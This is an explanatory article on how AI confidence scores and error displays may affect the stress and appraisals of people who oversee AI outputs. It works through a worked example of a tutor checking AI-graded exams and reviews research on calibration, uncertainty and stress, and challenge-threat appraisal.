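# How AI confidence and error information affects stress in people who oversee AI

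## What reviewers are shown and what they may feel

Many AI systems display how confident they are in an output, or how often they have been wrong. People who check these outputs have to read this information and act on it, which may affect how the work feels to them as well as how well they do it. Suppose an AI system has graded 200 exams for a statistics course, and a tutor has to check the grades. Beside each grade, the tutor sees a percentage, such as 90% or 60%, that shows how confident the system is. The tutor is the *reviewer*, the person who carries out the oversight, and the percentage is *confidence information*. It is not obvious whether the percentages make checking the grades easier or more stressful, and few studies examine the full sequence from what reviewers see to how they feel.

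The example is invented, but similar products exist. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) describes a tool that labels every AI grade high, medium or low confidence. Instructors can leave homework entirely to the software, and on exams they can accept only the high-confidence grades and review the rest by hand. Reviewers seem to want this kind of information. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), twelve people with grading experience checked AI-graded tests and then sketched a better screen for the job. Most of the groups asked for certainty scores.

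### Approving outputs and monitoring them

*Human oversight* is the assigned task of monitoring an AI system's operation or outputs and intervening when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that oversight is "deliberate", meaning that an organisation gives somebody the role and trains them for it. Intervening can mean correcting one output, halting the process, passing a case to someone senior, or having the system retrained. Being assigned the role probably also affects how the person feels, though this is an inference. Someone who asks a chatbot a question can shrug off a bad answer, whereas a tutor who oversees AI grading is responsible for the grades.

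Researchers disagree about what counts as oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) excludes monitoring system performance from oversight proper. Gaube and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, count it as oversight. They call it "systemic" when a developer watches for a slow loss of accuracy over many cases, and "real-time" when a radiologist corrects one patient's report. Under this wider definition, a course coordinator who looks only at monthly error rates is as much a reviewer as the tutor is.

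A sharper distinction is between approving outputs and monitoring them. If no grade reaches a student until the tutor clicks "accept", the tutor is a gate. If all 200 grades go out on Friday unless the tutor changes them, the tutor is a switch, able to redirect a process that runs without them. Baum and Laux (2026) use these two images in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* to clarify the common phrases "human in the loop" (the gate) and "human on the loop" (the switch). They argue that oversight in the legal and ethical sense is always the switch, and that a person who approves everything without real judgement isn't overseeing anything. This is a proposal about how to use words. Baum and Laux accept that the same tutor can hold both roles at once, but they warn that someone who helps run a process may lack the distance to oversee it.

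A reviewer may look at every output or only at samples, as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar. Monitoring can also happen after the fact. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months while they read the chat logs of an AI learning assistant, at least five conversations a week each. The students had received their answers long before, so the tutors' comments could at best improve later conversations. The project team put those comments into the assistant only once during the term.

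Most research on confidence displays comes from AI-assisted decision-making, where the system recommends and the participant decides. A reviewer who watches a stream of finished outputs mostly has to decide where to look, so the findings carry over to this job only with some caution.

### What the display can show

To prevent a risk, a reviewer needs to know enough about the system, its risks and what an intervention would do. Sterz and colleagues call this "epistemic access". Confidence and error information are two ways of providing it. *Confidence information* is any display of how likely the AI is to be right, for one output or averaged over many. *Error information* is any display of where, how often or in what way the AI has been wrong.

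| Type | Form | What the tutor might see |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Percentage | "62%" beside a grade |
| Confidence | Verbal phrase | "Fairly sure", or a level such as "low" |
| Confidence | Colour | An amber bar instead of a green one |
| Confidence | Average per category | "Question 3: 71% on average" |
| Error | Error rate | "8 in 100 grades on Question 3 were wrong last year" |
| Error | Flagged case | A warning mark on one exam that may have the wrong grade |
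| Error | Visible failure | Full points for a blank page |

A confidence score estimates how likely an AI's output is to be correct, while an error rate records how often the AI has been wrong. Reviewers can be shown either one without the other. A flag on a case falls somewhere between the two, since it usually marks a suspected error and may be mistaken.

Some of these forms are easy to misread. One example in Gaube and colleagues' framework is a tool that gives each head scan a probability of bleeding. A score of 3% is a confident "no", and the uncertain cases score near the middle of the scale, so a reviewer who reads the number as confidence will worry about the wrong scans. Based on the 2025 grading workshops, Faas and colleagues suggested that one average certainty value for each type of exercise could show a reviewer the AI's strengths and weaknesses better than a value on every test,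 though it would not point to any particular exam.

Sterz and colleagues describe a less familiar form of confidence information, the prediction set. The system gives a short list of answers instead of one, and the list is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least, say, 95% of the time. The decision goes through automatically if the list has one entry, and a person chooses if it has several. The tutor would see "7 or 8 points", and the length of the list, rather than a percentage, would indicate how confident the system is.

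Unlike the other information reviewers get, visible failures don't have to be designed. The AI does something plainly wrong and the person notices. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks), researchers planted defects that produced no obvious symptom. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task that went well came in between. The numbers are small and the paper treats the pattern as suggestive, but a failure may sharpen attention only very briefly.

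### Calibration

How useful a confidence score is depends on its *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a system gives 100 grades with 80% confidence each and 80 are right, it is well calibrated. If only 65 are right, it is overconfident, and if 95 are right, it is underconfident.

In the earlier example of 200 exams, suppose 140 grades have a confidence score of 90% and the other 60 have a score of 60%. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 14 of the first group are wrong (10% of 140) and 24 of the second (40% of 60), for a total of 38. A tutor who rechecks only the 60 low-scoring exams reads less than a third of the pile and can catch 24 of the 38 errors. The other 14 wrong grades go out to students with 90% beside them, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated. If the system were overconfident and only 80% of its "90%" grades were right, 28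 wrong grades would go out, and the tutor would see the same scores on the screen.

A useful confidence score has to be well calibrated and also separate likely errors from the rest. In the calibrated case, the AI was right on 162 of 200 exams, or 81%. A system that printed "81%" beside every grade would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help the tutor decide which exams to open first.

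People are poor at noticing when an AI's confidence is miscalibrated. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that only about 26% of participants who worked with an overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and about 29% of those with an underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. Most thought the confidence levels were appropriate. The group with the overconfident AI also relied on it wrongly more often than the group with a well-calibrated one. A reviewer who mistakes a bad display for a good one has no reason to feel uneasy, so low strain among reviewers is weak evidence that the display works.

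### Pleasantness and arousal

Psychologists use *affect* to mean feelings, moods and emotions, and many describe it along two dimensions. Pleasantness runs from displeasure to pleasure, and arousal, or activation, runs from sleepy to wide awake. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, arranged feelings in a circle on these two axes, with pleasure at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135° and displeasure at 180°. The lower half of the circle contains low-arousal states, such as calm on the pleasant side and sluggishness on the unpleasant side.

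Tension and worry are unpleasant and high in arousal, so they sit near distress. Enthusiasm is equally high in arousal but pleasant, so it sits near excitement. Boredom is unpleasant and low in arousal, close to feeling dull or drowsy. Workplace questionnaires follow the same layout. In one listed by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people report how often their job has made them feel tense, uneasy or worried, and how often calm, contented or relaxed. These two groups of feelings are at opposite ends of one diagonal across the circle.

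*Activated negative affect* means unpleasant feelings with high arousal, such as tension and worry. "Activated" refers to the arousal and does not imply that the display triggered the feeling, so the term applies to a tutor who is on edge about a train strike. It does not apply to a tutor who is drowsy after two hours of reading percentages, because their arousal is low. *The SMART model of work design* (Parker and Knight, 2024) lists activated negative affect among the psychological states that connect the features of a job with job satisfaction. *Strain* is a looser, everyday word that also covers tiredness after a long session.

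The extra adjective is worth keeping because plain "negative affect" is often misread. In one widely used version of the circle, the term covers only the dimension with distress at its high end, so neither sadness nor dullness counts as high negative affect. Many researchers take it to mean all unpleasant feelings. LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams (2024), in *There is no happiness in positive affect*, examined a random sample of 140 empirical articles and found signs of the misreading in over half of those that used the model. The same confusion could affect research on oversight. In the three-month field study by Faas and colleagues, tutors called their task boring, tiring and tedious, which are all low-arousal complaints. If a confidence display made such a reviewer alert and anxious instead, a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant might show no change.

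What a reviewer feels also depends on *appraisal*, the person's judgement of what a situation demands and whether they can cope with it. In a *challenge appraisal*, the person judges that they can meet the demand and stand to gain or grow from it. In a *threat appraisal*, they judge that the demand may exceed their *coping resources* and bring harm or loss. These resources include skill, self-confidence, time, control and support. An experienced tutor with a free afternoon may see sixty doubtful exams as a challenge, while a new tutor with twenty minutes until the deadline may see them as a threat.

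Extra information about an AI could plausibly either reduce or increase a reviewer's stress. *Toward Affective XAI* (2021) compared people's facial expressions when an AI gave explanations and when it did not. Based on appraisal theory, the paper suggests that the explanations may have brought clarity to some participants and extra stress and burden to others. This is an interpretation of facial expressions, and it concerns explanations rather than confidence scores.

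### Two opposed predictions

Faas and colleagues' 2025 framework for oversight screens links the reviewer's understanding of the AI, with certainty values as the example, to both challenge appraisals and activated negative affect. Workshop participants saw no certainty scores during the grading task, so the study proposes this link but did not test it. The framework also leaves open whether these feelings would increase or decrease.

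One prediction is that showing confidence scores lowers strain by removing doubt about where to look. Without scores, the tutor faces 200 exams, any of which might be wrong, and has no good reason to stop checking before the last one. With scores, the tutor has 60 to read closely and can justify starting there. A psychologist in the workshops said that confidence levels would let reviewers start with the AI's least certain grades, "where they need me most". This suggests that scores could make reviewers' work more useful as well as reduce it, but the psychologist was describing a feature that the group had only imagined. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of interface designs for high-stakes decisions, offers some support from people who saw real scores. Showing the AI's confidence levels improved participants' performance, though people can perform better without finding the work easier.

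The opposite prediction is that the display raises strain, because it adds demands and exposes possible mistakes. The tutor has to read and weigh each score, and may doubt it. A participant in that same study said, "I wasn't sure if I should trust the confidence level." The score can also make a mistake harder to excuse. If the tutor accepts a grade with 55% beside it and the grade turns out to be wrong, a student who appeals can point to the warning on the screen. Without the score, nothing on the screen would have set that grade apart from the other 199. Even high scores offer limited comfort to a tutor who understands them, since about 14 of the grades at 90% are wrong and the screen doesn't show which.

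*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) provides the best short case for this side. Participants diagnosed breast cancer with the help of an AI system whose displayed confidence varied. When the displayed confidence was low, they trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and took longer to make a diagnosis. The extra time may well have been worthwhile, since a doubtful suggestion deserves a second look, but a reviewer with a long list of doubtful cases would need that extra time for each one. Diagnosis times can't show whether this added work causes tension, and the participants were making the decisions themselves, not overseeing a system that made them.

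## Why uncertainty can be stressful

Both predictions about confidence scores assume that people dislike uncertainty. Psychologists have mostly studied the link between uncertainty and stress in tasks that involve no AI.

Short-lived stress involves both feelings and bodily changes. *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor*, which compares two ways to cause stress in the laboratory, lists the feelings as anxiety, pressure and tension. These are close to what this field calls activated negative affect. The bodily changes include higher blood pressure, a faster heartbeat, a stronger skin response and the release of the hormone cortisol.

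### An experiment with electric shocks

The best-known evidence that stress follows uncertainty moment by moment comes from *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016). In the study, 45 adults played a guessing game of 320 rounds. In each round, participants saw one of two rocks on a screen and had about a second to predict whether a snake was under it. Whenever there was a snake, they received a painful electric shock to the left hand.

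The researchers changed the odds every 26 to 38 rounds without telling participants. Sometimes one rock hid a snake 90% of the time and the other 10%, and at other times the split was 70/30 or 50/50. Participants had to keep relearning the odds from experience, and they predicted correctly in 68% of rounds.

Every few rounds, participants rated their current stress on a sliding scale. The researchers also had usable skin conductance readings from 37 people and pupil readings from 22. Skin conducts electricity better when people sweat, and pupils widen with arousal.

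Participants' beliefs about the odds can't be observed directly, so the researchers estimated them for each round by fitting a learning model to each person's predictions. They distinguished three kinds of uncertainty. *Irreducible uncertainty* is what remains even when someone knows the odds, as with a coin toss. *Estimation uncertainty* comes from not knowing the odds yet, and *volatility uncertainty* from not knowing how stable they are.

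Irreducible uncertainty predicted the stress ratings best. Participants felt most stressed when they believed that a shock was 50% likely and less stressed as the chance approached 0% or 100%, so an almost certain shock was less stressful to anticipate than one that was as likely as not. Pupil size and skin conductance also peaked near 50%. Recent shocks separately raised the stress ratings.

Uncertainty predicted stress reliably but far from perfectly. A statistical model that combined uncertainty, recent shocks and the previous stress rating explained about a quarter of the variation in stress ratings. Irreducible uncertainty was the best predictor for an estimated 41% of participants, a larger share than for any of the three alternatives.

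Stress that rises and falls with uncertainty may be useful. Participants whose stress ratings followed uncertainty more closely also predicted the snakes better, while their average stress level had no such relationship with performance. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a tutor who feels more stress over doubtful exams than over the others may be working well.

The bodily measures need to be interpreted more cautiously than the ratings because, as de Berker and colleagues note, pupils also widen with uncertainty when people are playing for rewards. A reviewer's wide pupils could therefore indicate tension or interest, and only asking the reviewer how pleasant the experience feels would distinguish the two.

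### From shock odds to confidence scores

To apply this finding to a confidence score, one needs a measure of how uncertain a given percentage is. De Berker and colleagues used p × (1 − p), where p is the believed probability of a shock. A common alternative with a similar shape is *entropy*, which for an outcome with two possibilities is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p can stand for the probability that the AI is right. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. At 95% confidence, the first term is 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.07, and the second is 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.22, for a total of 0.29 bits.

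| AI confidence | Entropy | p × (1 − p), as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 19% |
| 70% | 0.88 bits | 84% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 100% |

Entropy triples as confidence falls from 95% to 70%, but rises only slightly between 70% and 50%. If a tutor's stress followed the same curve, a grade at 70% confidence would be almost as stressful as one at 50%. Below 50%, entropy falls again, because a grade with 5% confidence is almost certainly wrong and the tutor knows to redo it.

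In the earlier example of 200 exams, the AI reports 90% confidence in 140 grades and 60% in the other 60. Without these scores, a tutor who knows only that the AI is 81% accurate overall faces 0.70 bits of uncertainty per exam. With calibrated scores, uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits for each of the 140 exams and rises to 0.97 for each of the 60, which lowers the average to 0.62. But a tutor who uses the scores as intended will focus on the 60 exams where uncertainty rose. On this reasoning, the display could reduce the tutor's stress about the exams overall but increase it while they are checking grades.

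### Why a wrong grade is unlike a shock

This prediction relies on an analogy, since de Berker and colleagues did not study reviewers, and the analogy may not hold. The shocks hurt participants immediately, whereas a wrong grade hurts the student rather than the tutor, perhaps weeks later. Participants also found out each outcome within seconds, but a tutor may never learn whether a grade they accepted was right, which could make the stress milder or make it last longer.

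Reviewers can also reduce their uncertainty by checking the AI's work. A tutor who sees a score of 55% can read the exam. Participants in the experiment earned five pence for a correct prediction, but they knew from the instructions that it could not prevent a shock. De Berker and colleagues cite older experiments in which rats had weaker stress responses if they could predict or control the timing of shocks. Control is one of a reviewer's coping resources, so a low score may cause little stress if the reviewer has enough time to check.

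Grading errors also vary in severity, whereas each participant's shocks had a fixed strength. Entropy doesn't capture this variation because it depends only on probability. Suppose wrongly failing a student is 100 times as bad as misplacing half a point. A 5% chance of the wrongful fail then carries ten times the expected harm of a 50% chance of the misplaced half point, so the tutor has good reason to worry more about the grade marked 95% confident.

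Finally, felt stress in the experiment followed participants' own estimates of the odds more closely than the true odds. Participants had formed those estimates from experience, but a tutor who is simply given a number may not believe it or take it in. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were only slightly less confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was low, at about 5.5 to 5.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.9 when it was high. A reviewer may therefore feel much less uncertainty than the system displays.

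### When uncertainty harms and when it helps

Outside the laboratory, uncertainty doesn't always feel bad. Franssen, Verstegen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological uncertainty in human experience and behavior*, reviewed 27 articles on psychological uncertainty. They define it as the mental experience of lacking knowledge, which prevents accurate prediction and shapes emotions and behaviour. Eleven articles described harmful effects and ten described beneficial ones, including four that described both.

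Some of the harms linked to uncertainty in other settings might also affect people who oversee AI. Junça-Silva and Caetano (2023) followed office workers day by day and found that uncertainty was associated with more negative feelings, which were in turn associated with poorer adaptation to change at work. Alquist and colleagues (2020) found that people who faced uncertainty behaved as if they were mentally tired. In a live hostage negotiation exercise, Alison and colleagues (2015) linked uncertainty about the decision itself to delaying it.

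The benefits of uncertainty tend to appear in pleasant situations. People who had won a prize stayed pleased for longer when they didn't know which prize it was, and school pupils grew more curious when a lesson left something unresolved. Uncertainty seems to intensify whatever feeling the situation already produces. This suggests it is more likely to be unpleasant for reviewers, who are usually unsure whether something has gone wrong, though some may enjoy looking for errors.

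Whether uncertainty is stressful also depends on how a person judges it. Dağtaş and Şahinkarakaş (2024) studied a class of 23 foreign-language learners. Those who saw uncertainty as encouraging or challenging felt satisfied and happy, while those who judged it negatively reported stress, nervousness, boredom and sadness. The class was small, but these reports suggest that uncertainty can cause low-arousal discomfort as well as tension.

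Researchers mostly measure uncertainty by asking people about it. Of the eleven articles with a usable measure, eight used rating scales or multiple-choice questions, one had people draw a line on a scale, and one used a slider from 0 to 100. The hostage study instead coded what participants said and wrote. Franssen and colleagues warn that making a situation less predictable doesn't always make people feel uncertain, since they can be wrongly sure of themselves, and recommend that experimenters check whether it did. For research on oversight, this would mean asking reviewers how uncertain they feel after they see a 60% score and, separately, how tense they are.

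The review provides little support for firm conclusions about AI. Its search excluded records that contained the term "AI", and none of the final 27 articles came from human factors, the field that studies people working with machines. The review also reports Greco and Roger (2003) inconsistently, first citing it as evidence that an unknown threat raises cardiovascular reactivity and later saying it found no significant relationship between the two.

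### Intolerance of uncertainty

Two tutors with the same exams and scores may still react differently. *Intolerance of uncertainty* is a lasting tendency to hold negative beliefs about uncertainty and its effects. It is a trait of the person rather than the task, and researchers measure it with a questionnaire.

Whitecross and Smithson (2023) surveyed 398 people, in a study that Franssen and colleagues include, and connected this trait to two kinds of curiosity. More tolerant people associated uncertainty with interest and expected good outcomes. Less tolerant people explored mainly to escape the discomfort of not knowing, and they expected bad outcomes. This suggests that both tutors might open the 60 doubtful exams, the more tolerant one out of interest and the less tolerant one for relief. The less tolerant tutor might also go on to check the 140 exams at 90% confidence, because the AI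 could still be wrong about some of them. If a study counted only how many exams each tutor checked, researchers could mistake this unease for diligence.

Intolerance of uncertainty may not simply mean a stronger bodily reaction to it. De Berker and colleagues found that people who scored higher on this trait tended to have smaller pupils, the reverse of what one might expect. They report this in one sentence and the pupil sample was small, so the evidence is weak. They also found that people who reported more stress in their lives made predictions as though the odds were less stable. Some of reviewers' sensitivity to uncertainty may come from outside the job.

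### Doubt that checking can and cannot remove

A score of 60% can have different causes. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) defines *aleatoric uncertainty* as the result of variability or ambiguity in the data, and *epistemic uncertainty* as the result of a gap in what the system has learned, for instance because it had too few training examples. It adds that predictive uncertainty combines both. Epistemic uncertainty is usually described as reducible, because more examples can shrink it, and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. However, *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* points out that published definitions of the two conflict, even for a simple yes-or-no prediction.

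For a reviewer, the useful distinction is whether more checking will settle the doubt, and this only partly matches the technical distinction. If a student solved a problem by an unusual method, the system may lack examples of it, but the tutor can read the solution and decide. If the scan is blurred, even a large amount of similar training data may not help the system, but the tutor can fetch the original paper. If the marking guide is so vague that an answer could fairly earn 6 or 7 points, rereading won't settle the mark.

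The vague marking guide seems the most likely of these cases to cause lasting strain, because the tutor has to sign off on a grade without ever resolving the doubt. The shock experiment gives this some support, since participants' stress was more closely related to irreducible uncertainty than to not knowing the odds. But participants couldn't check anything before the shock came, so the experiment can't show how much checking would have reduced their stress.

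*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 80 participants, on whether people respond differently to the two technical kinds of uncertainty in AI advice. Participants estimated the price of a home, saw a price range from an AI and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the middle of the range. Someone who starts at $100,000, sees a range centred on $200,000 and ends at $150,000 has moved halfway and scores 0.5.

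In the first experiment, one group learned that the AI's uncertainty came from the data, and the other learned that it came from limits in the AI's knowledge. Both groups relied less on the advice as the range widened. The drop looked somewhat steeper in the limited-knowledge group. The paper's conclusion reports this as a finding, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

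In the second experiment, one group saw only the price range, while the other also saw a level for each kind of uncertainty, from very low to very high. Average reliance was nearly the same in the two groups. Among people who saw the levels, reliance fell from 0.88 when both were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. The two kinds of uncertainty did not differ significantly in their effect. An exploratory analysis found that people rejected advice more often when they could see that one of the levels was high.

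*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) found a clearer difference, in the opposite direction to Holstein's trend. Its 240 participants predicted health insurance costs. Both kinds of uncertainty reduced reliance compared with advice without any, but randomness in the data reduced it more than limited knowledge did. It is too early to say which kind reduces reliance more, because one experiment found a difference and two found no significant difference.

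These experiments measured what people did with advice, and people could rely on it less out of calm judgement as easily as out of worry. Asrzad and colleagues found that people were modestly more satisfied when the AI communicated its uncertainty, which is weak evidence against the idea that such information is simply unpleasant. But satisfaction is not a measure of arousal, and a tutor can be glad of a warning and still be tense about it. Holstein and colleagues left out questions about participants' confidence because people already had two difficult concepts and many decisions to deal with. Their participants had also completed a tutorial and passed a comprehension test. A tutor who found two uncertainty levels beside each of 200 grades would have at least as much to take in, possibly without a tutorial or test beforehand.

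## When a demand is judged a challenge or a threat

Two tutors may react differently to the same 60% confidence score because they differ in their tolerance of uncertainty or in how they appraise the score. Psychologists developed appraisal theory to explain stress in general, and only a few studies have applied it to people who work with AI.

### What is at stake, and can I cope?

Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman set out the best-known version of the theory in their 1984 book *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping*. *Primary appraisal* is the judgement of what is at stake. A score of 60% might mean an unfair grade and an angry student, a chance to catch an error that matters, or little if the exam is only for practice. *Secondary appraisal* is the judgement of what one can do about it. Horan, Nakahara and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Review of the Challenge-Hindrance Stress Model* that the two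 happen together, despite their names, and that the second can inform the first. A tutor who knows they can reread the exam in three minutes may stop seeing the score as a problem.

Some ways of coping are also better than others. Horan and colleagues give the example of a work deadline. One person sets aside more time or asks for help, while another procrastinates, plays down its importance or drinks to avoid thinking about it. A tutor might avoid the problem by accepting a doubtful grade and trusting that the AI is usually right. In a study that recorded only clicks, this would look like overreliance on the AI, even though the tutor was worried and accepted the grade to stop worrying.

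### Weighing demands against resources

Jim Blascovich and colleagues built on this theory in the *biopsychosocial model*, which treats appraisal as a balance between demands and resources and adds predictions about the body. *The effects of challenge and threat states on performance outcomes* (Hase, Nietschke and colleagues, 2025) lists uncertainty, danger and effort among the demands, and familiarity, knowledge, skills, personality and social support among the resources. Resources that just match the demands are enough for a challenge state. Some factors affect both demands and resources. For example, a tutor who knows the marking guide well has more resources and faces less uncertainty.

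A confidence score could affect both sides too. The model doesn't predict which effect is larger, so it is compatible with both opposing predictions about confidence displays.

The model applies when people have to act and care about the result. According to *An Integrative Framework of Stress, Attention, and Visuomotor Performance*, people disengage if their resources far exceed or fall far short of the demands, and the model does not directly cover boredom or apathy. This limit matters for oversight, which can be dull for long stretches. The model may describe a tutor better when a warning appears than during the hour before.

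Appraisals are also quick and changeable. *Understanding Police Performance Under Stress* describes them as largely automatic and outside conscious control, and as shifting whenever perceived demands or resources change. A tutor might find a 60% score manageable in the early afternoon but find the same score threatening when the workday is almost over and there is less time to deal with it.

### Feeling challenged and threatened at once

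The biopsychosocial model places challenge and threat at opposite ends of one continuum. Lazarus and Folkman's older view treated them as separate judgements that a person can make at the same time. In *Challenge and Threat*, Uphill, Rossato and colleagues (2019) argue for a return to the older view, and that a person may feel challenged, threatened, both or neither.

The evidence cited for judging a demand as both a challenge and a threat comes largely from research on emotions. Athletes have reported mixed feelings before a competition, and university students were more likely to report being both happy and sad on the day they moved out than on an ordinary day. This support is indirect, because feeling two emotions is not quite the same as making two appraisals. But a tutor could see sixty doubtful exams as a chance to show skill and also dread missing an error. On a single scale from threat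 to challenge, this tutor might score in the middle, as might a colleague who doesn't care about the exams.

Uphill and colleagues also argue that threat does not necessarily harm performance. A worried tutor might check more carefully than a relaxed one, but their review covers athletes and does not test this.

### Stressful features of a job

The similar-sounding *challenge–hindrance framework* traditionally classifies the features of a job rather than a person's judgement of them. Both kinds of stressor cause strain, but challenge stressors also offer growth, while hindrance stressors get in the way. *The Challenge–Hindrance–Threat Appraisal Framework* lists workload, time pressure, responsibility and complexity as typical challenge stressors, and unclear roles, conflicting roles and bureaucratic procedures as typical hindrance stressors.

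A hindrance blocks a goal, whereas a threat is the prospect of harm or loss. Software that takes a minute to open each exam is a hindrance to the tutor, and a possible formal complaint from a student is a threat.

People don't always react to demands as the framework predicts. Horan and colleagues describe a study in which workload, unclear roles and conflicting roles were each related to both challenge and hindrance appraisals, and only responsibility was related to challenge alone. In another study, people judged time pressure to be about equally a challenge and a hindrance. A meta-analysis by Mazzola and Disselhorst found some support for the framework's predictions about task performance but not for its predictions about strain.

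Researchers therefore need to ask reviewers how they experience a confidence display, rather than assume it is a challenge stressor because it adds complexity or a hindrance because it slows people down. Horan and colleagues recommend asking about a specific situation, before people know how it turned out. For the tutor, that would mean answering a short question when a doubtful exam appears on the screen, before anyone knows whether the grade was wrong.

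### Scoring the balance

The most common questionnaire has two items, one about demands and one about resources. Hase and colleagues found that 60% of the recent studies with a self-report measure used some version of it. Researchers score it by either subtracting the demand rating from the resource rating or dividing the demand rating by the resource rating.

In this invented example, four tutors see an exam with a 60% confidence score. Each tutor rates how demanding the check will be and how well they can cope with it, both from 1 to 7.

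| Tutor | Demands | Resources | Resources minus demands | Demands divided by resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, free afternoon | 4 | 6 | +2 | 0.67 |
| New, twenty minutes left | 6 | 4 | −2 | 1.50 |
| Fully stretched | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Barely interested | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |

The first tutor's positive score indicates challenge and the second's negative score indicates threat, though both see the same display. *Emotion Regulation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that people with experience of a task tend to show the challenge state, which fits the first row. Giving the new tutor another hour might raise their resources from 4 to 6 and their score from −2 to 0, with no change to the AI or the display.

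The last two rows show a problem that Uphill and colleagues raise about ratios, and it also affects subtraction. One of these tutors is working at their limit and the other is hardly involved, yet each formula gives them the same score. The two formulas can also give conflicting results. Ratings of 1 for demands and 2 for resources give the same ratio as 3 and 6, but the differences are 1 and 3. A study of reviewers would do better to report both ratings and to ask separately about possible gain and possible harm.

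### Signs in the heart and blood vessels

Because people can't always report a quick, automatic judgement, researchers also measure physical signs of it. *Overcoming the threat of anti-bias interventions* describes the usual markers. When people engage with a task, their heart beats faster and harder, whether they feel challenged or threatened. Two other measures are supposed to distinguish the states: *cardiac output*, the amount of blood the heart pumps per minute, and *total peripheral resistance*, how strongly the blood vessels resist the flow. In a challenge state, cardiac output rises and resistance falls, whereas in a threat state cardiac output stays about the same and resistance rises.

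Cardiac output is heart rate multiplied by the volume of blood pumped per beat. Suppose two tutors at rest both have a heart rate of 70 beats a minute and pump 70 millilitres per beat, or 4.9 litres a minute. When the doubtful exams appear, both heart rates rise to 84. The first tutor's heart now pumps 75 millilitres per beat, so output rises to 6.3 litres a minute. The second tutor's heart pumps only 60, so output barely changes, to 5.0 litres a minute. Resistance is roughly average blood pressure divided by cardiac output. If the first tutor's blood pressure stays the same, their resistance falls, and if the second tutor's rises noticeably, their resistance rises. A watch that recorded only heart rate would show no difference between the two tutors.

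Researchers dispute what these patterns mean. Uphill and colleagues summarise a critique by Wright and Kirby, who argue that Blascovich's group took its predictions about bodily responses from an earlier theory that defined challenge and threat differently. In that theory, challenge meant a chance of growth and threat meant possible harm. The biopsychosocial model defines both by the balance of demands and resources, so the earlier theory's predictions may not apply to it. Uphill and colleagues add that the usual interpretation neglects the parasympathetic nervous system, which slows the heart.

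### How well the measures predict performance

Hase and colleagues meta-analyzed 62 studies, nearly all published from 2017 to 2024, with 7,418 participants in total. People in a more challenged state generally performed better than people in a more threatened one. But the effects were small, and the relationship between cardiac output alone and performance was not statistically significant.

The simple questionnaires predicted performance at least as well as the cardiovascular measures. In studies with a low risk of bias, self-reported appraisal had a correlation of 0.18 with performance, so it accounted for about 3% of the variation. The correlation between vascular resistance and performance in low-risk studies was only −0.05, with a confidence interval that included zero. An index that combines the two cardiovascular markers had a correlation of 0.08 with performance when measured before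 the task and 0.16 when measured during it. These correlations are too weak for an employer to predict which reviewers will miss errors from either a questionnaire or a heart monitor.

Attempts to repeat individual findings have had mixed results. In 2023, Jewiss and colleagues found that a challenge state benefited cricket batting. In 2024, they could not repeat a well-known finding that athletes' preseason challenge and threat states predicted their performance during the season. But Hase and colleagues found no study with a significant result in the opposite direction, and most of their tests showed little sign of publication bias.

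The analysis is less helpful for judging whether the effect differs between settings. Hase and colleagues attribute almost all of the variation between results to sampling error, but then conclude that the true effect varies, which does not follow. The participants were young, about 22 on average, and the most common tasks were mathematics and computer games. The two tasks closest to what reviewers do, visual search and sustained attention, each appeared in only one study. Because the analysis covered performance but not feelings, it can't show how strongly a threat appraisal produces tension.

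### Appraisals of transparent and opaque AI

*Employees’ Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences’ Transparency and Opacity* (Yu, Li and Fan, 2023) reports an experiment that directly measured challenge and threat appraisals of AI. The researchers recruited 400 people with work experience through a Chinese online platform and kept 375 valid responses. Participants read about a sales executive at a drinks company who works with an AI system to forecast weekly sales. In one version, which 191 people read, the system gave only its forecast. In the other, which 184 read, it also gave information about how it had reached the forecast. All participants then answered a questionnaire with scales from 1 to 7.

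| Average rating | Opaque AI | Transparent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge appraisal | 4.80 | 5.34 |
| Threat appraisal | 2.92 | 2.65 |
| Trust in the AI | 3.97 | 5.48 |

Transparency raised challenge appraisals by about half a point and lowered threat appraisals by about a quarter of a point. People rated challenge higher than threat in both groups, although Yu and colleagues had expected the opaque AI to seem more of a threat than a challenge. The correlation between challenge and threat was −0.32 in the opaque group and −0.24 in the transparent group. If they were two ends of a single scale, it should be much closer to −1, so these results support measuring them separately.

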